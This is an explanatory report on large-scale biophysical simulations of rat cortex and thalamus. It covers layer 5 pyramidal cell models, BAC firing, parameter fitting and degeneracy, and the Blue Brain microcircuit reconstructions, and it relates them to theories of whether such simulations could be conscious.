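# Large-scale biophysical simulations of cortex and thalamus, and whether they could be conscious

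## Cortex, thalamus and what it means to simulate them

A biophysical simulation of brain tissue is a computer program that calculates the voltages and currents of model neurons from equations for their membranes, channels and connections. Since the 1990s, researchers have written such programs for pieces of the cerebral cortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Some also include the thalamus, a paired structure deep in the brain that passes most sensory signals to the cortex and receives many signals back. Most of these researchers wanted to know how cortical circuits work.

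Several theories of consciousness, in the sense of subjective experience, concern the cortex and thalamus, and one of them concerns a single type of cortical cell and its thalamic connections. Whether a computer simulation of this tissue reproduces what those theories require depends partly on whether the program contains the right cells, branches and connections, or only simplified stand-ins for them. It also depends on philosophical questions that adding detail to the program may not help answer.

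### Neurons, layers and the layer 5 pyramidal cell

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. At rest, its inside is at roughly −70 millivolts relative to the outside. Proteins in its membrane, called ion channels, let charged atoms through when open. If the voltage near the cell body (the soma) rises past a threshold, channels open in a cascade and the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that runs down its output fiber, the axon. The axon ends in synapses, junctions where the spike releases a chemical that raises or lowers the next cell's voltage. Most synapses sit on dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its input.

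The cortex has six layers, numbered from the surface down. The review *Inter-laminar microcircuits across neocortex* describes the textbook division of labor, in which layer 4 receives sensory input from the thalamus, the layers above it contain a dense network of connections within the cortex, and the larger pyramidal cells of layers 5 and 6 generate most of the output to the rest of the brain.

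Pyramidal cells are named for the shape of their soma. The most important type for this report is the thick-tufted cell of lower layer 5, which Ramaswamy and Markram (2015) describe in detail in *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron*. Basal dendrites spread from the bottom of its soma. A single apical dendrite rises from the top through the layers above and ends in layer 1 in fine branches called the apical tuft. Its axon leaves the cortex and reaches the thalamus, striatum, brainstem and other regions.

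The basal dendrites mostly receive sensory signals by way of the thalamus and lower cortical areas. The tuft mostly receives feedback from higher cortical areas and from parts of the thalamus that carry no particular sensory message. Suzuki and Aru (2025) point out in *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?* that layer 1, where the tuft lies, has the densest excitatory synapses of any cortical layer. This arrangement makes little sense on the older view of dendrites as passive cables, because a signal fades with distance and the tuft is as far from the soma as an input can get.

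The dendrites' own spikes resolve the puzzle. Enough input to the tuft sets off local spikes in its thin branches, and several together can trigger a larger calcium spike near the point where the apical dendrite divides, which reliably makes the soma fire a burst. A burst is also much more likely when the tuft and the base receive input at nearly the same time (one form of this is backpropagation-activated calcium spike firing, or BAC firing). The cell's apical–somatic coupling is how strongly events in the tuft and the soma affect each other, and it varies with the state of the animal.

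### The thalamus, and the difference between an input and a loop

Anatomists long divided the thalamus into specific nuclei, each relaying one kind of signal to one region of cortex, and non-specific nuclei, which project diffusely. The lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays visual signals, is the standard example of a specific nucleus. More recent work classifies individual cells as core or matrix. Core cells project mainly to layer 4 of a single area, while matrix cells project widely across the cortex and end mostly in its superficial layers, where the apical tufts are. The two classifications match only roughly, because many nuclei contain both kinds of cell. Bachmann, Suzuki and Aru (2020) also note in *Dendritic Integration Theory* that some single cells project specifically to one area and non-specifically to another.

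Matrix and core cells also differ in their effect on waking in mice. Honjoh, Sasai and colleagues (2018), in *Regulation of cortical activity and arousal by the matrix cells*, made matrix cells in the ventromedial nucleus of mice responsive to light, then activated them during non-REM sleep. The mice woke within ten seconds in more than 80% of trials. Stimulating core cells in a nucleus that relays whisker sensations did not wake any mice faster than a dummy stimulus did. The groups were small, with four mice each, and the effect of matrix stimulation did not extend to REM sleep, the phase in which most dreaming occurs.

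The reticular nucleus is an unusual part of the thalamus because it sends its output to other thalamic nuclei and none to the cortex (*The Contribution of Thalamocortical Core and Matrix Pathways to Sleep Spindles*). Its cells are inhibitory, and fibers running between the thalamus and cortex branch into it, so it can reduce signaling in both directions. It also generates sleep spindles, the short bursts of rhythmic activity typical of non-REM sleep.

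Cortex sends signals back to the thalamus by at least two routes. Cells in upper layer 6 project to the same part of the thalamus that sends them input, and *Corticothalamic Pathways in Auditory Processing* counts the projection from primary auditory cortex among the largest feedback pathways in the auditory system. Thick-tufted layer 5 cells project to higher-order thalamus, which overlaps heavily with the non-specific thalamus and receives much of its input from cortex. Those thalamic cells project onward to other cortical areas and back to the area the signal came from. Koster and Mo (2026), in *The role of transthalamic pathways in perception*, describe the onward connections as "drivers", strong synapses that carry the main signal, and the returning ones as "modulators", weaker synapses that adjust how the target responds.

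One cortical area can activate another through the thalamus. In *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness*, Aru, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) describe an experiment in which activating layer 5 cells in the primary touch area of mouse cortex also activated the secondary touch area. Chemically silencing the thalamic nucleus between the two areas abolished the effect. But nobody has yet isolated a complete pathway of this kind in a behaving animal. Koster and Mo stress that experiments so far have manipulated only one part of the pathway at a time.

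A claim that a simulation "includes the thalamus" can describe two quite different programs. In the first, the modeler plays recorded or invented spike trains into layer 4 and the cortex sends nothing back, so the model has only thalamic input. In the second, model cortical cells project to model thalamic cells, whose next output depends on what the cortex just did. This is a thalamocortical loop. Deleting the cortex from the program would change the thalamic activity only in the second case.

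### The ladder of models

*Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* (Ramezanian-Panahi, Abrevaya and colleagues, 2022) surveys brain models at levels from single ion channels to whole populations of neurons. Most of what follows concerns three of these levels.

The coarsest kind of model is the neural mass model, which replaces thousands of neurons with a few equations for their collective activity, such as their average firing rate. It needs little computing power and can reproduce rhythms like those recorded by scalp electrodes. But it doesn't represent individual spikes or the connections between individual cells, so a layer 5 pyramidal cell appears at most as part of an average.

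On the next rung each neuron exists separately but as a single point, with one voltage and no dendrites. The simplest common version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R I$$

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V_rest its resting value, I the current flowing in and R the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage returns toward rest. The equation doesn't generate spikes, so when V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike, sends it to the neuron's targets and resets V.

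Suppose a model neuron has a resting voltage of −70 mV, a threshold of −50 mV, a resistance of 100 megaohms and a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A steady current of 0.15 nanoamperes adds 15 mV, so the voltage levels off at −55 mV and the neuron never fires. With twice the current, the voltage rises toward −40 mV, by about 1.5 mV in the first millisecond and then more slowly, and crosses the threshold after 20 × ln 3, or about 22 milliseconds. If each spike resets the voltage to rest, the neuron fires about 45 times a second.

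Now suppose the doubled current comes from two separate inputs of 0.15 nanoamperes. The equation gives the same result whether both arrive near the soma or one arrives there and the other at the tuft, because it doesn't represent location. In a real layer 5 cell the results can be very different, since the second arrangement is more likely to produce a burst. Some point neuron models have extra variables that produce bursts or fatigue. But a model with only one voltage cannot have an active tuft and a quiet soma at the same time, so it cannot represent apical–somatic coupling.

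A multi-compartment model represents a neuron's shape by dividing the cell into short pieces, or compartments, each with its own voltage and channels. Current flows between neighboring compartments in proportion to the difference in their voltages. The channel equations are usually based on the four differential equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley wrote for the squid giant axon, one for the voltage and three for the opening and closing of channels. The program has to solve equations like these for every kind of channel in every compartment. Biologists know of more than 300 types of ion channel, so even a very detailed model includes only some of them.

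Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that simulating one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million arithmetic operations per second, based on figures for point neurons and for neurons with five compartments. Models with hundreds of compartments per cell need far more. Getting enough data is a harder problem than computation, because each added channel or branch brings parameters that somebody has to measure or guess, and many different settings often fit recordings of normal activity equally well.

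Even the most detailed models leave out things that could matter for consciousness. Standard compartment models handle fast electrical events well, but most omit glial cells and the chemistry inside the neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues find that neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole populations of neurons respond, are still largely missing from brain models. This is a problem for theories about the layer 5 cell, because a model could reproduce the cell's dendritic tree perfectly and still lack the mechanism that controls apical–somatic coupling. Suzuki and Aru report that this coupling depends on slow-acting receptors for glutamate and acetylcholine, which probably work by releasing calcium stored inside the cell.

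### What the theories take consciousness to depend on

In dendritic integration theory, Bachmann and colleagues propose that consciousness depends on the coupling between tuft and soma in layer 5 pyramidal cells. On their view, non-specific thalamus controls this coupling, the cells project back to it, and cortical activity that bypasses this circuit is unconscious. The main evidence comes from mice. When Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum stimulated the tufts directly with light, the somas fired rapidly in awake animals but little or not at all under each of three anesthetics. Silencing a non-specific thalamic nucleus in awake mice also broke the coupling. This last result is good evidence about what controls the coupling, but it does not show that an animal without the coupling has no experience. In a closely related theory, apical amplification theory, the tuft turns the cell's signal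 up or down without adding content of its own, as *Apical amplification* explains.

Thalamocortical theories are an older and looser family, from which dendritic integration theory descends. According to Aru and colleagues, they share the claim that consciousness depends on the interplay between cortex and thalamus, not on any particular area of cortex. They differ over the roles of different thalamic cells. *Thalamic contributions to the state and contents of consciousness*, a 2024 review, assigns matrix cells to wakefulness and the threshold for perceiving something, and core cells to keeping the content of perception stable. Critics answer that the changes seen in the thalamus under anesthesia may merely result from changes in the cortex. The role of the cortex is also in question, because cats and rats without one behave much like intact animals, a finding that Suzuki and Aru acknowledge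 but set aside. If those animals are conscious, both of these families of theories focus on the wrong tissue, or on only part of the tissue that matters.

Integrated information theory, the main causal-structure theory, holds that consciousness belongs to a physical system whose parts affect one another in a way that would be lost if the system were divided into separate pieces, however the division was made. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how far this is true of a system. What the system computes does not determine whether it is conscious. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) argue from the theory that a digital computer could simulate a person's behavior, possibly by simulating the neurons, without having the person's experience. But a silicon brain with the right physical organization would be conscious just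 as people are, according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021).

### Simulating a process and having it

Whether a simulation has the property it models depends on the property. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really does add, but a simulated hurricane leaves the computer dry. People often use examples like the hurricane to argue that a simulated brain would not be conscious. Whether consciousness is that kind of property is disputed. Computational functionalists hold that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, as it is for addition. Biological naturalists, as described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, hold that consciousness needs a living substrate, which would make simulating a brain more like simulating a hurricane.

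In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) distinguish several relations that the word "simulation" tends to blur together. In external simulation, an observer reads a machine's states as standing for something else, as when a modeler takes a number in memory to be a membrane voltage. Implementation also requires the machine's states to change as the modeled states would, across a range of inputs and disturbances and not just in one recorded run. A system intrinsically realizes a structure when those states are also real causal divisions within the machine itself, so that disturbing one changes what the machine does next. Duplication means copying the physical makeup as well.

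A good biophysical simulation aims at least for implementation. Zanichelli and colleagues would call such a program an emulation, meaning a model that produces the right outputs by reproducing their internal causes, though they leave aside the question of consciousness. Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness depends on intrinsic computational organization, then anything that realizes that organization is conscious, whatever an observer calls it. They do not claim that any present computer meets this condition. Findlay and colleagues would reject the premise that consciousness depends on computational organization. In their analysis, the computer's physical units must have the same cause-and-effect structure as the simulated system, and a conventional machine can perfectly simulate a system without sharing that structure.

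## Modelling a pyramidal cell whose upper and lower dendrites interact

For dendritic integration theory, the first thing to check in a simulated cortex is whether its model neurons can support apical–somatic coupling. Modelers usually test for this with BAC firing, and most of their target values come from one set of experiments on rat cortical slices.

### What the slice experiments found

Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann (1999), in *A new cellular mechanism for coupling inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, attached three electrodes to individual layer 5 pyramidal cells from the rat's touch cortex, one at the soma and two on the apical dendrite. They injected a brief current, shaped like the effect of synaptic input, high on the dendrite, on average 693 micrometers from the soma. At the soma, they injected a pulse just strong enough to make the cell fire once.

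A modest current in the dendrite almost faded out before it reached the soma. The somatic spike traveled backward up the dendrite as far as the tuft, getting smaller and broader on the way, but a single spike did not set off a calcium spike there. When the two inputs came a few milliseconds apart, the dendrite fired a calcium spike and the soma fired two or three times, at about 100 spikes per second. The backward-traveling spike roughly halved the dendritic current needed for a calcium spike, to an average of 1.1 nanoamperes (nA). All 27 cells responded this way, including 21 that did not burst when current went into the soma alone.

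The timing has to be quite exact. In eight cells, the threshold for a calcium spike was lowest when the dendritic current began 5 milliseconds after the somatic one. If the dendritic current came more than 10 milliseconds after, a calcium spike was slightly harder to trigger than with no somatic spike, and this lasted for about 100 milliseconds. Later papers, such as *Modeling the calcium spike as a threshold triggered fixed waveform* (2015), often give a wider window of 20 to 30 milliseconds. The figures are compatible because a dendritic current well above the minimum can trigger a calcium spike even when the timing is less exact.

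A single spike in one neighboring inhibitory cell could abolish the calcium spike and the burst while leaving the first somatic spike intact. Stronger inhibition blocked the calcium spike even when it came up to 400 milliseconds earlier. When Larkum and colleagues replaced the dendritic electrode with stimulation of real fibers in layer 1, pairing fully worked in only three of ten cells. The others gave a weak calcium spike or none until a drug reduced inhibition. They suspected that without inhibition, cells in a connected cortex would burst continuously. A network model therefore needs inhibitory synapses on the upper dendrites as well as the right pyramidal cell.

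### One equation for each compartment

In a multi-compartment model, every piece of the cell has its own voltage equation. Pastorelli, Yegenoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Simplified two-compartment neuron with calcium dynamics*, give a general form, which for compartment *i* amounts to:

$$C_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = g_{L,i}(E_{L,i} - V_i) + \sum_{c} I_{c,i} + \sum_{r} I_{r,i} + \sum_{j} g_{ij}(V_j - V_i)$$

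The capacitance C_i sets how much charge it takes to change the voltage V_i. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage toward E_L. The next two are the currents through the compartment's ion channels and synapses. The last is the axial current from each neighboring compartment *j* through a conductance g_ij, and the neighbor loses as much charge as the compartment gains.

Each channel current has the form that Hodgkin and Huxley introduced:

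$$I_c = \bar{g}\, m^x h^y (E - V)$$

Here ḡ is the conductance with every channel open, and E is the voltage at which no current flows. The variable m measures how far the channels have activated, and h measures how far they remain free of inactivation. Both range from 0 to 1. The exponents x and y depend on the channel type.

To see what the axial term does, take a soma joined to a single dendritic compartment by a conductance g_C, and ignore the soma's own channels. If the dendrite holds a steady voltage V_d, the soma settles where leak and axial current cancel:

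$$V_s - E_L = \frac{g_C}{g_C + g_L}\,(V_d - E_L)$$

If g_C is half the leak conductance, the soma receives a third of the dendrite's depolarization. A synaptic input that raises the dendrite by 14 mV then raises the soma by less than 5 mV, far short of the 20 mV or so that a typical neuron needs to fire. A calcium spike raises the dendrite by about 75 mV and lasts long enough for the soma to rise by the full 25 mV.

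The calcium spike comes from positive feedback. Axial current from the somatic spike, boosted by sodium channels along the trunk, reaches the upper dendrite and adds to the depolarization from the synapses. Calcium channels begin to open. Because E for calcium is far above the resting voltage, calcium flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more calcium channels. Past a certain point, this feedback becomes self-sustaining. The spike ends when the accumulated calcium opens potassium channels that pull the voltage back down. During the spike, axial current flows toward the soma, which fires its burst.

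A passive dendrite is modeled without voltage-dependent channels, leaving only leak and axial current. It is linear, so its response to two injected currents together is the sum of its responses to each alone. It can carry a signal to the soma, but it cannot amplify its own depolarization into a spike, however many compartments it has.

### How Hay and colleagues fitted the cell

Hay, Hill and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Neocortical Layer 5b Pyramidal Cells*, built a detailed model cell that many later modelers have borrowed. They started from the reconstructed shape of one cell from a 36-day-old rat and divided it into about 200 compartments, none longer than 20 micrometers. They gave it ten kinds of active current, including two sodium and two calcium currents, and took the channels' opening and closing speeds from published measurements.

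Nobody had measured well how densely each channel sits in each part of the cell, and most of the model's 22 free parameters were these densities. Hay and colleagues also had to decide, in part, where to put the calcium channels. They placed a "hot zone" between 685 and 885 micrometers from the soma, around where experiments had located the calcium spike. One type of calcium channel was 100 times denser there than elsewhere on the apical dendrite, and the other was 10 times denser.

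The model had to match 20 measured features. Ten described how the soma fires during a two-second current, such as the rate, the delay before the first spike and the shape of each spike. Ten described BAC firing, including the height and width of the calcium spike, a burst of exactly three somatic spikes, and the size of the backward-traveling spike at two points on the dendrite. Hay and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to search for parameters that reproduced these features. It simulated 1,000 candidate sets, kept and recombined the ones with the smallest errors, altered some values at random, and repeated this for 500 generations. A run took two to five days on hundreds of processor cores. They accepted a set if every feature fell within two or three standard deviations of the experimental average.

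Here is one of the models they fitted to BAC firing, next to a real cell from the 1999 experiments.

| Input | Real cell | Model cell |
|---|---|---|
| Weak current in the upper dendrite only | 0.3 nA: soma rises 1.4 mV, no spike | 0.5 nA: soma rises 2.5 mV, no spike |
| Brief pulse at the soma only | One spike | 1.9 nA: one spike |
| Both, 5 milliseconds apart | Calcium spike and a burst | Calcium spike and three somatic spikes |
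| Strong current in the upper dendrite only | 1.2 nA: calcium spike | 2.5 nA: calcium spike and two somatic spikes |

The model fires one spike in total when the weak inputs arrive separately and three when they arrive together. The extra spikes are caused by a calcium spike, which a passive dendrite would not produce.

When Hay and colleagues fitted only the somatic features, they got 52 acceptable sets of parameters. Their example from this group matched the somatic recordings well, including firing rates at currents they had not used in the fit. But its upper dendrite was nearly inert. Somatic spikes faded as they traveled up it, and even intense stimulation of the dendrite produced no calcium spike. One cause was a fast potassium channel, whose density in the dendrite was about 40 times the highest that allowed BAC firing. The somatic features could not rule out this density. When they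 replaced three of the dendritic values, including this one, with values from a model that could fire calcium spikes, the dendrite produced a calcium spike.

Conversely, the BAC-only model in the table fired too slowly when a steady current drove its soma. Fitting all 20 features at once didn't work, even with a much larger population. So Hay and colleagues took the BAC model that did best on the somatic features, kept its dendrite unchanged, and refitted the soma, which gave four acceptable models.

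The best of the four models also reproduced a behaviour it had not been fitted to. In real cells, a rapid enough train of somatic spikes can trigger a calcium spike with no dendritic input, on average at around 100 spikes per second. The model did so at 120 but not at 70. It also predicted that extra current near the soma, imitating the "up state" in which cortical cells are close to threshold, would shrink the window for BAC firing from about 25 milliseconds to 5 and lengthen the burst to five spikes. If that is right, measurements from quiet slices overstate how far apart the two inputs can arrive in a living brain and still trigger BAC firing.

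### Two compartments instead of two hundred

Several groups have reduced the cell to a soma and one upper compartment to save computing time in large networks. *Spike-timing prediction in cortical neurons with active dendrites* (Naud, Bathellier and Gerstner, 2014) tested whether such a model could predict the spike times of real cells receiving noisy current at both sites. *Action potential initiation in a two-compartment model of pyramidal neuron* (Yi, 2017) used only five variables. *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* (Whyte, Müller and colleagues, 2025) used a two-compartment cell in a model of perception.

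In the neuron of Pastorelli and colleagues, for example, the soma is an elaborated integrate-and-fire neuron, and the upper compartment has a calcium current, a running calcium concentration and the potassium current that ends the calcium spike. Pastorelli and colleagues fitted the model to the four situations in the table above, and it fires a burst of three spikes when the two weak inputs coincide. They also required it to behave like an ordinary point neuron when the upper compartment gets no input, so that other modelers can use it in existing networks. The simpler model saves computing time but doesn't reduce the guesswork, because the fit had more than 30 parameters, which is more than the Hay model had.

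The reduced model keeps the calcium spike, the burst, and the interaction between two inputs. It also keeps the coupling as a number, g_C, which a modeler can lower to imitate a change of brain state; Pastorelli and colleagues set it to zero for deep sleep or anesthesia. The model omits the dendrite between the two ends, so a somatic spike does not travel along it. Instead, the program waits for a set delay and then delivers an input of fixed size to the upper compartment. *A NEST-based framework unlocks massively parallel simulation of networks of multi-compartment neurons* (2026), which builds on the same neuron, acknowledges that two compartments cannot support backward-traveling spikes as a detailed model does. Two compartments also cannot represent local spikes in separate branches of the tuft. To recover some of this detail, Pastorelli and colleagues describe an intermediate cell with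 six compartments for the upper dendrites and eight for the lower ones, plus the soma and the calcium compartment.

A two-compartment model may be enough for a theory that depends only on whether the tuft and the soma interact, but it is a poor choice for studying why some real cells have this interaction and others don't.

### Many fits, and the wrong cells

Hay and colleagues found 899 acceptable sets of parameters when they searched for BAC firing alone. Across those sets, the density of one calcium channel ranged from zero to 211 picosiemens per square micrometer. *Higher-order interactions in neuronal function* (2025) reports 110,128 models of mouse layer 5 pyramidal cells that all met its criteria. Modelers call this variety of solutions degeneracy. Real neurons also reach similar firing patterns with different mixtures of channels, so degeneracy isn't simply a defect of the method.

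Degeneracy becomes a problem when researchers use a model for something it was not fitted to do. Some of the acceptable parameter sets in the Hay study include little or no M-current, a type of potassium current, in the upper dendrite. Acetylcholine acts on this current, so two models could agree on all ten BAC features and still respond differently to a simulated change in acetylcholine, which someone modeling waking and sleep would want to make. Reva, Rössert and colleagues (2023), in *A universal workflow for creation, validation, and generalization of detailed neuronal models*, found a similar divergence in two layer 5 models that scored about equally well. During the same test, one relied more on calcium current and less on sodium current than the other.

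Hay and colleagues also fitted the somatic features with almost passive dendrites, which had only leak and one slow current, and found 139 acceptable parameter sets with similar values at the soma. Modellers who judge a cell by its somatic firing may therefore be tempted to leave its dendrites passive, since they will see little or no loss and the simulation will run faster.

Parameters that work in one cell's shape may also fail in another's, yet network builders routinely copy one set into many shapes. The best Hay model, moved unchanged into a second rat cell of similar shape, fired a full BAC burst in response to a somatic pulse alone. In a third cell, whose apical dendrite divided only 200 micrometers from the soma, even its somatic firing was wrong, and a new search for parameters that would produce BAC firing in that shape failed.

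Real cells vary in a similar way. Galloni, Laffere and Rancz (2020), in *Apical length governs computational diversity of layer 5 pyramidal neurons*, tested thick-tufted cells in two neighboring visual areas of the mouse, after blocking one kind of inhibition to make BAC firing more likely. They found BAC firing in 10 of 21 cells in the primary area and 1 of 18 in the secondary area, where apical trunks were shorter, averaging 313 micrometers against 409. When they put the Hay parameters into a short-trunked model cell, with the hot zone moved to fit, BAC firing disappeared, and raising the calcium channel density up to eightfold did not restore it. Their simplified model suggests that length matters because a spike broadens as it travels along an active trunk, so a longer trunk delivers a wider spike, which is more effective at opening the calcium channels.

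This is evidence against any theory that treats BAC firing as a general property of layer 5 cells. The evidence isn't conclusive, because slices lack the chemical environment of a waking brain, but a model in which every layer 5 cell behaves like those in the rats' touch cortex probably overestimates BAC firing.

*Distinctive biophysical features of human cell-types* (2023), a review, reports that human and rodent layer 5 cells share some electrical properties, such as how their two main types differ in resting voltage and input resistance, but this doesn't establish that the human tuft and soma interact as they do in rats. Cells in the upper layers differ more clearly between the species, and detailed data on human dendrites often come from those cells. For instance, *Spatial characterization of backpropagating action potential-evoked Ca2+ signals* (2026) maps calcium signals in human layer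 2 and 3 cells along the first 150 micrometers of the trunk. The hot zone in the Hay model is in a different type of cell and begins more than four times as far out.

### Checking a methods section for BAC firing

Papers call a neuron model "detailed" for many reasons, and the number of compartments is one of the least informative. The meaning of "compartment" also varies between papers. *Active dendrites enable robust spiking computations despite timing jitter* (2026) uses a layer 5 cell with "85 compartments and 439 segments", where the segments are the pieces with separate voltages. A table of channels by location is usually more useful. To produce BAC firing, a cell needs calcium channels in the upper apical dendrite and a way to carry the somatic spike there, which in a detailed model means sodium channels along the trunk.

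*BluePyOpt* (2016), which presents a software tool for fitting neuron models, is a good place to try this. Its main example is the thick-tufted layer 5 cell that the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate rodent brains, published in 2015. The parameter table gives the apical dendrite sodium channels, two kinds of potassium channel and the slow current I_h. Calcium channels appear only in the soma and the axon. So the dendrite is active and a somatic spike can travel up it, but it cannot produce a calcium spike, which means the cell cannot do BAC firing at any setting within the table's limits. The fitted features include somatic responses and the height of the backward-traveling spike at two points, but no calcium spike. Modelers still use the cell as a benchmark. *Accurately fitting biophysical neuron models to experimental voltage data enabled by meta-learning* (2026) fits 24 of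 its parameters and lists the same four apical channel types.

The newer Blue Brain cell of Reva and colleagues is harder to judge. It has calcium channels in the apical dendrite, and the fit includes the calcium level there after a somatic spike. But neither the fitted features nor the validation tests include a calcium spike or paired somatic and dendritic input. Reva and colleagues say that the models rest on somatic recordings and would benefit from dendritic calcium imaging. Those recordings came from rats 14 to 16 days old, while the youngest animals in the 1999 BAC experiments were 28 days old. The cell might produce BAC firing, but somebody would have to run the paired test to find out. Readers assessing any model with the right channels can look for a figure showing that test.

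If the cell is part of a network, the methods should also state where its synapses go. In *Spatially targeted inhibitory rhythms differentially affect neuronal integration* (2026), a layer 5 cell with dendritic calcium spikes has excitatory synapses all over its dendritic tree and two groups of inhibitory synapses, one near the soma and one farther out. This lets inhibition suppress the dendritic spike without silencing the soma, as it did in the slices. Inhibition couldn't do this in a network that delivers all its input to the soma, even if every cell were a perfect Hay cell.

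## Reconstructing a piece of rat cortex: the Blue Brain models

To put cells like these into a network, a modeler has to decide which of them connect, how many synapses each connection has, and how strong those synapses are. Nobody had measured most of this for any piece of mammalian cortex when *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) described the Blue Brain Project's first large circuit. The researchers measured what they could and used algorithms to infer the rest. The circuit covers 0.29 cubic millimeters of the touch cortex that serves the hind limb in two-week-old rats, a volume about the size of a grain of sand.

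### From brain slices to a running circuit

The team began by recording from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of cortex and staining them. The stain was good enough in 2,052 cells for experts to classify them by the shape of their branches, and the team traced 1,009 of those into the computer. Together with published descriptions, these classifications gave 55 morphological types. Slicing cuts off branches, so a program restored the missing ends. It then made extra copies with slightly different branch angles and lengths, because the circuit needed far more cells than anyone had traced.

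Published counts of neurons in this tissue ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimeter. That was too few to account for the number of synapses, so Markram and colleagues counted again and found about 109,000. Their model block is a six-sided column, 2.1 millimeters tall, that runs through all the layers and holds about 31,000 neurons, 87% of them excitatory. It is just wide enough for the dendrites at its center to be about as dense as in a larger piece of tissue. A program placed each cell body at random within its layer and gave it a shape whose branches reached the right layers.

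The next step, the wiring, is the most disputed. Wherever a model axon passed close enough to a model dendrite, the program marked a possible synapse, and it found about 640 million such contacts. Turning all of them into synapses would have produced far too many connections. In one example, an inhibitory cell would have connected to almost every pyramidal cell within reach. So the program pruned the contacts in three passes:

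1. It deleted contacts at random, which removed the connections with implausibly many synapses.
2. It deleted connections that had too few contacts left, because real connected pairs usually share several synapses.
3. The remaining synapses still sat too close together along the axons, so it deleted whole connections at random until the spacing matched measurements.

About 37 million synapses, or 6% of the contacts, survived, forming about 8 million connections between pairs of cells. Markram and colleagues used the length of dendrite still free to estimate that axons from outside the block would add another 147 million. The total of 184 million is close to the 182 million they calculated from electron microscope images, but the model contains only a fifth of the synapses its neurons should have.

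To give the model cells their electrical behavior, the team recorded how more than 3,900 neurons responded to steps of current and sorted the responses into 11 types. Combining these types with the cells' shapes gave 207 "morpho-electrical" types. The team fitted channel densities with a search like the one Hay and colleagues used, copied the fitted densities into other cells of the same type, and kept the roughly 40% that passed further tests. Ten of the 11 electrical types are inhibitory. All the excitatory cells share the remaining type because excitatory cells from rats this young showed no significant bursting. The lack of a bursting excitatory type and the lack of dendritic calcium channels in the project's published layer 5 cell both limit the circuit's use for studying BAC firing.

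The synapses required more guesswork. The circuit has 1,941 kinds of connection between morphological types, and experimenters had measured the strength of only a few. The published strengths gave responses that were too small. Markram and colleagues attributed this to a known recording error and raised the excitatory strengths about threefold and the inhibitory ones about twofold. They gave every unmeasured connection the average strength for its broad class, such as excitatory onto inhibitory. For ten kinds of connection that they had held back, the predicted and measured responses had a correlation of 0.6, which is respectable, but the prediction for any particular connection could still be quite wrong.

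### Calcium and the switch between two kinds of activity

Markram and colleagues first simulated the circuit as if it were a slice in a dish, injecting a steady current into each soma to keep the cells near threshold. About once a second, the network produced a burst that began in layer 5 and spread through the other layers.

The fluid around a slice usually contains calcium at 2 millimolar (mM), about twice the level in a living brain. When the team lowered calcium to 1 mM in the model, the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly, with little coordination. They then recorded from real slices at high and low calcium and found the same change. This is probably the study's best evidence for the model, because the prediction came before the recordings.

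Calcium has this effect because it makes a spike more likely to release transmitter at a synapse, and excitatory and inhibitory synapses differ in their sensitivity to it. The program adjusts each synapse's release probability according to a curve taken from experiments, rather than simulating calcium moving through the tissue. Lowering calcium from 2 to 1.3 mM shifts the balance between excitatory and inhibitory responses by a factor of about 3.5 in favor of inhibition. At high calcium, inhibition can't act fast enough to stop excitation from amplifying itself.

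The transition is sharp, and near it a drop in calcium of only 0.15 mM greatly reduced correlated firing. The threshold ranged from 1.23 to 1.31 mM in circuits built from the measurements of five different animals. The two regimes respond differently to input from the thalamus. At 2 mM, a single spike in as few as four thalamic fibers set off an all-or-none wave that crossed the whole simulated area. At 1.25 mM, the response grew with the number of fibers and stayed local.

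The two regimes only loosely resemble sleep and waking. The model has no neuromodulators, and it did not reproduce the alternation between active "up" states and silent "down" states seen in living cortex. Markram and colleagues suggest that those states may require the thalamus, other cortical areas or neuromodulation.

### What the builders mean by "without parameter tuning"

For their comparisons with living animals, Markram and colleagues picked one copy of the circuit and left its parameters alone, a policy they called "zero tweak". They had not built the circuit to match any of the findings they tested:

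- After a simulated flick of a whisker, most responding cells fired within 10 to 20 milliseconds, with inhibitory cells generally first, as in anesthetized rats. Fewer cells than in the rats reduced their firing.
- Excitatory inputs to different neurons were strongly correlated, but inhibition largely canceled the correlation, as earlier theoretical work had proposed.
- Groups of three layer 5 cells fired in repeating sequences with precise timing.
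- Some cells ("choristers") fired in step with the population and others ("soloists") did not. The model had somewhat too many choristers.

These are real successes, especially since many of the recordings came from adult animals and other cortical areas. But although the matches came "without parameter tuning", the team had already fitted the channel densities and corrected the synaptic strengths. They also ran all these tests near the transition, typically with calcium around 1.25 mM, although they cite 0.9 to 1.1 mM as the usual level in a living brain. At 1 mM the three-cell sequences vanished, so at least some of the matches depend on a setting the team chose for the whole network.

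### Scaling up to eight areas

*Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to most of the rat's primary touch cortex, excluding the part that serves the whiskers. Michael Reimann led a companion paper on the anatomy. The larger model, earlier versions of which had already circulated, uses the newer neuron models of Reva and colleagues.

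| | Markram and colleagues | Isbister and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue | One column of the hind-limb area | Eight areas of touch cortex |
| Neurons | About 31,000 | 4.2 million |
| Synapses between model neurons | 37 million | 13.2 billion |
| Morphological types | 55 | 60 |
| Morpho-electrical types | 207 | 208 |
| Sources of thalamic fibers | One nucleus | Two nuclei |
| Stand-in for other missing input | Steady current into the soma | Fluctuating conductance at the soma |

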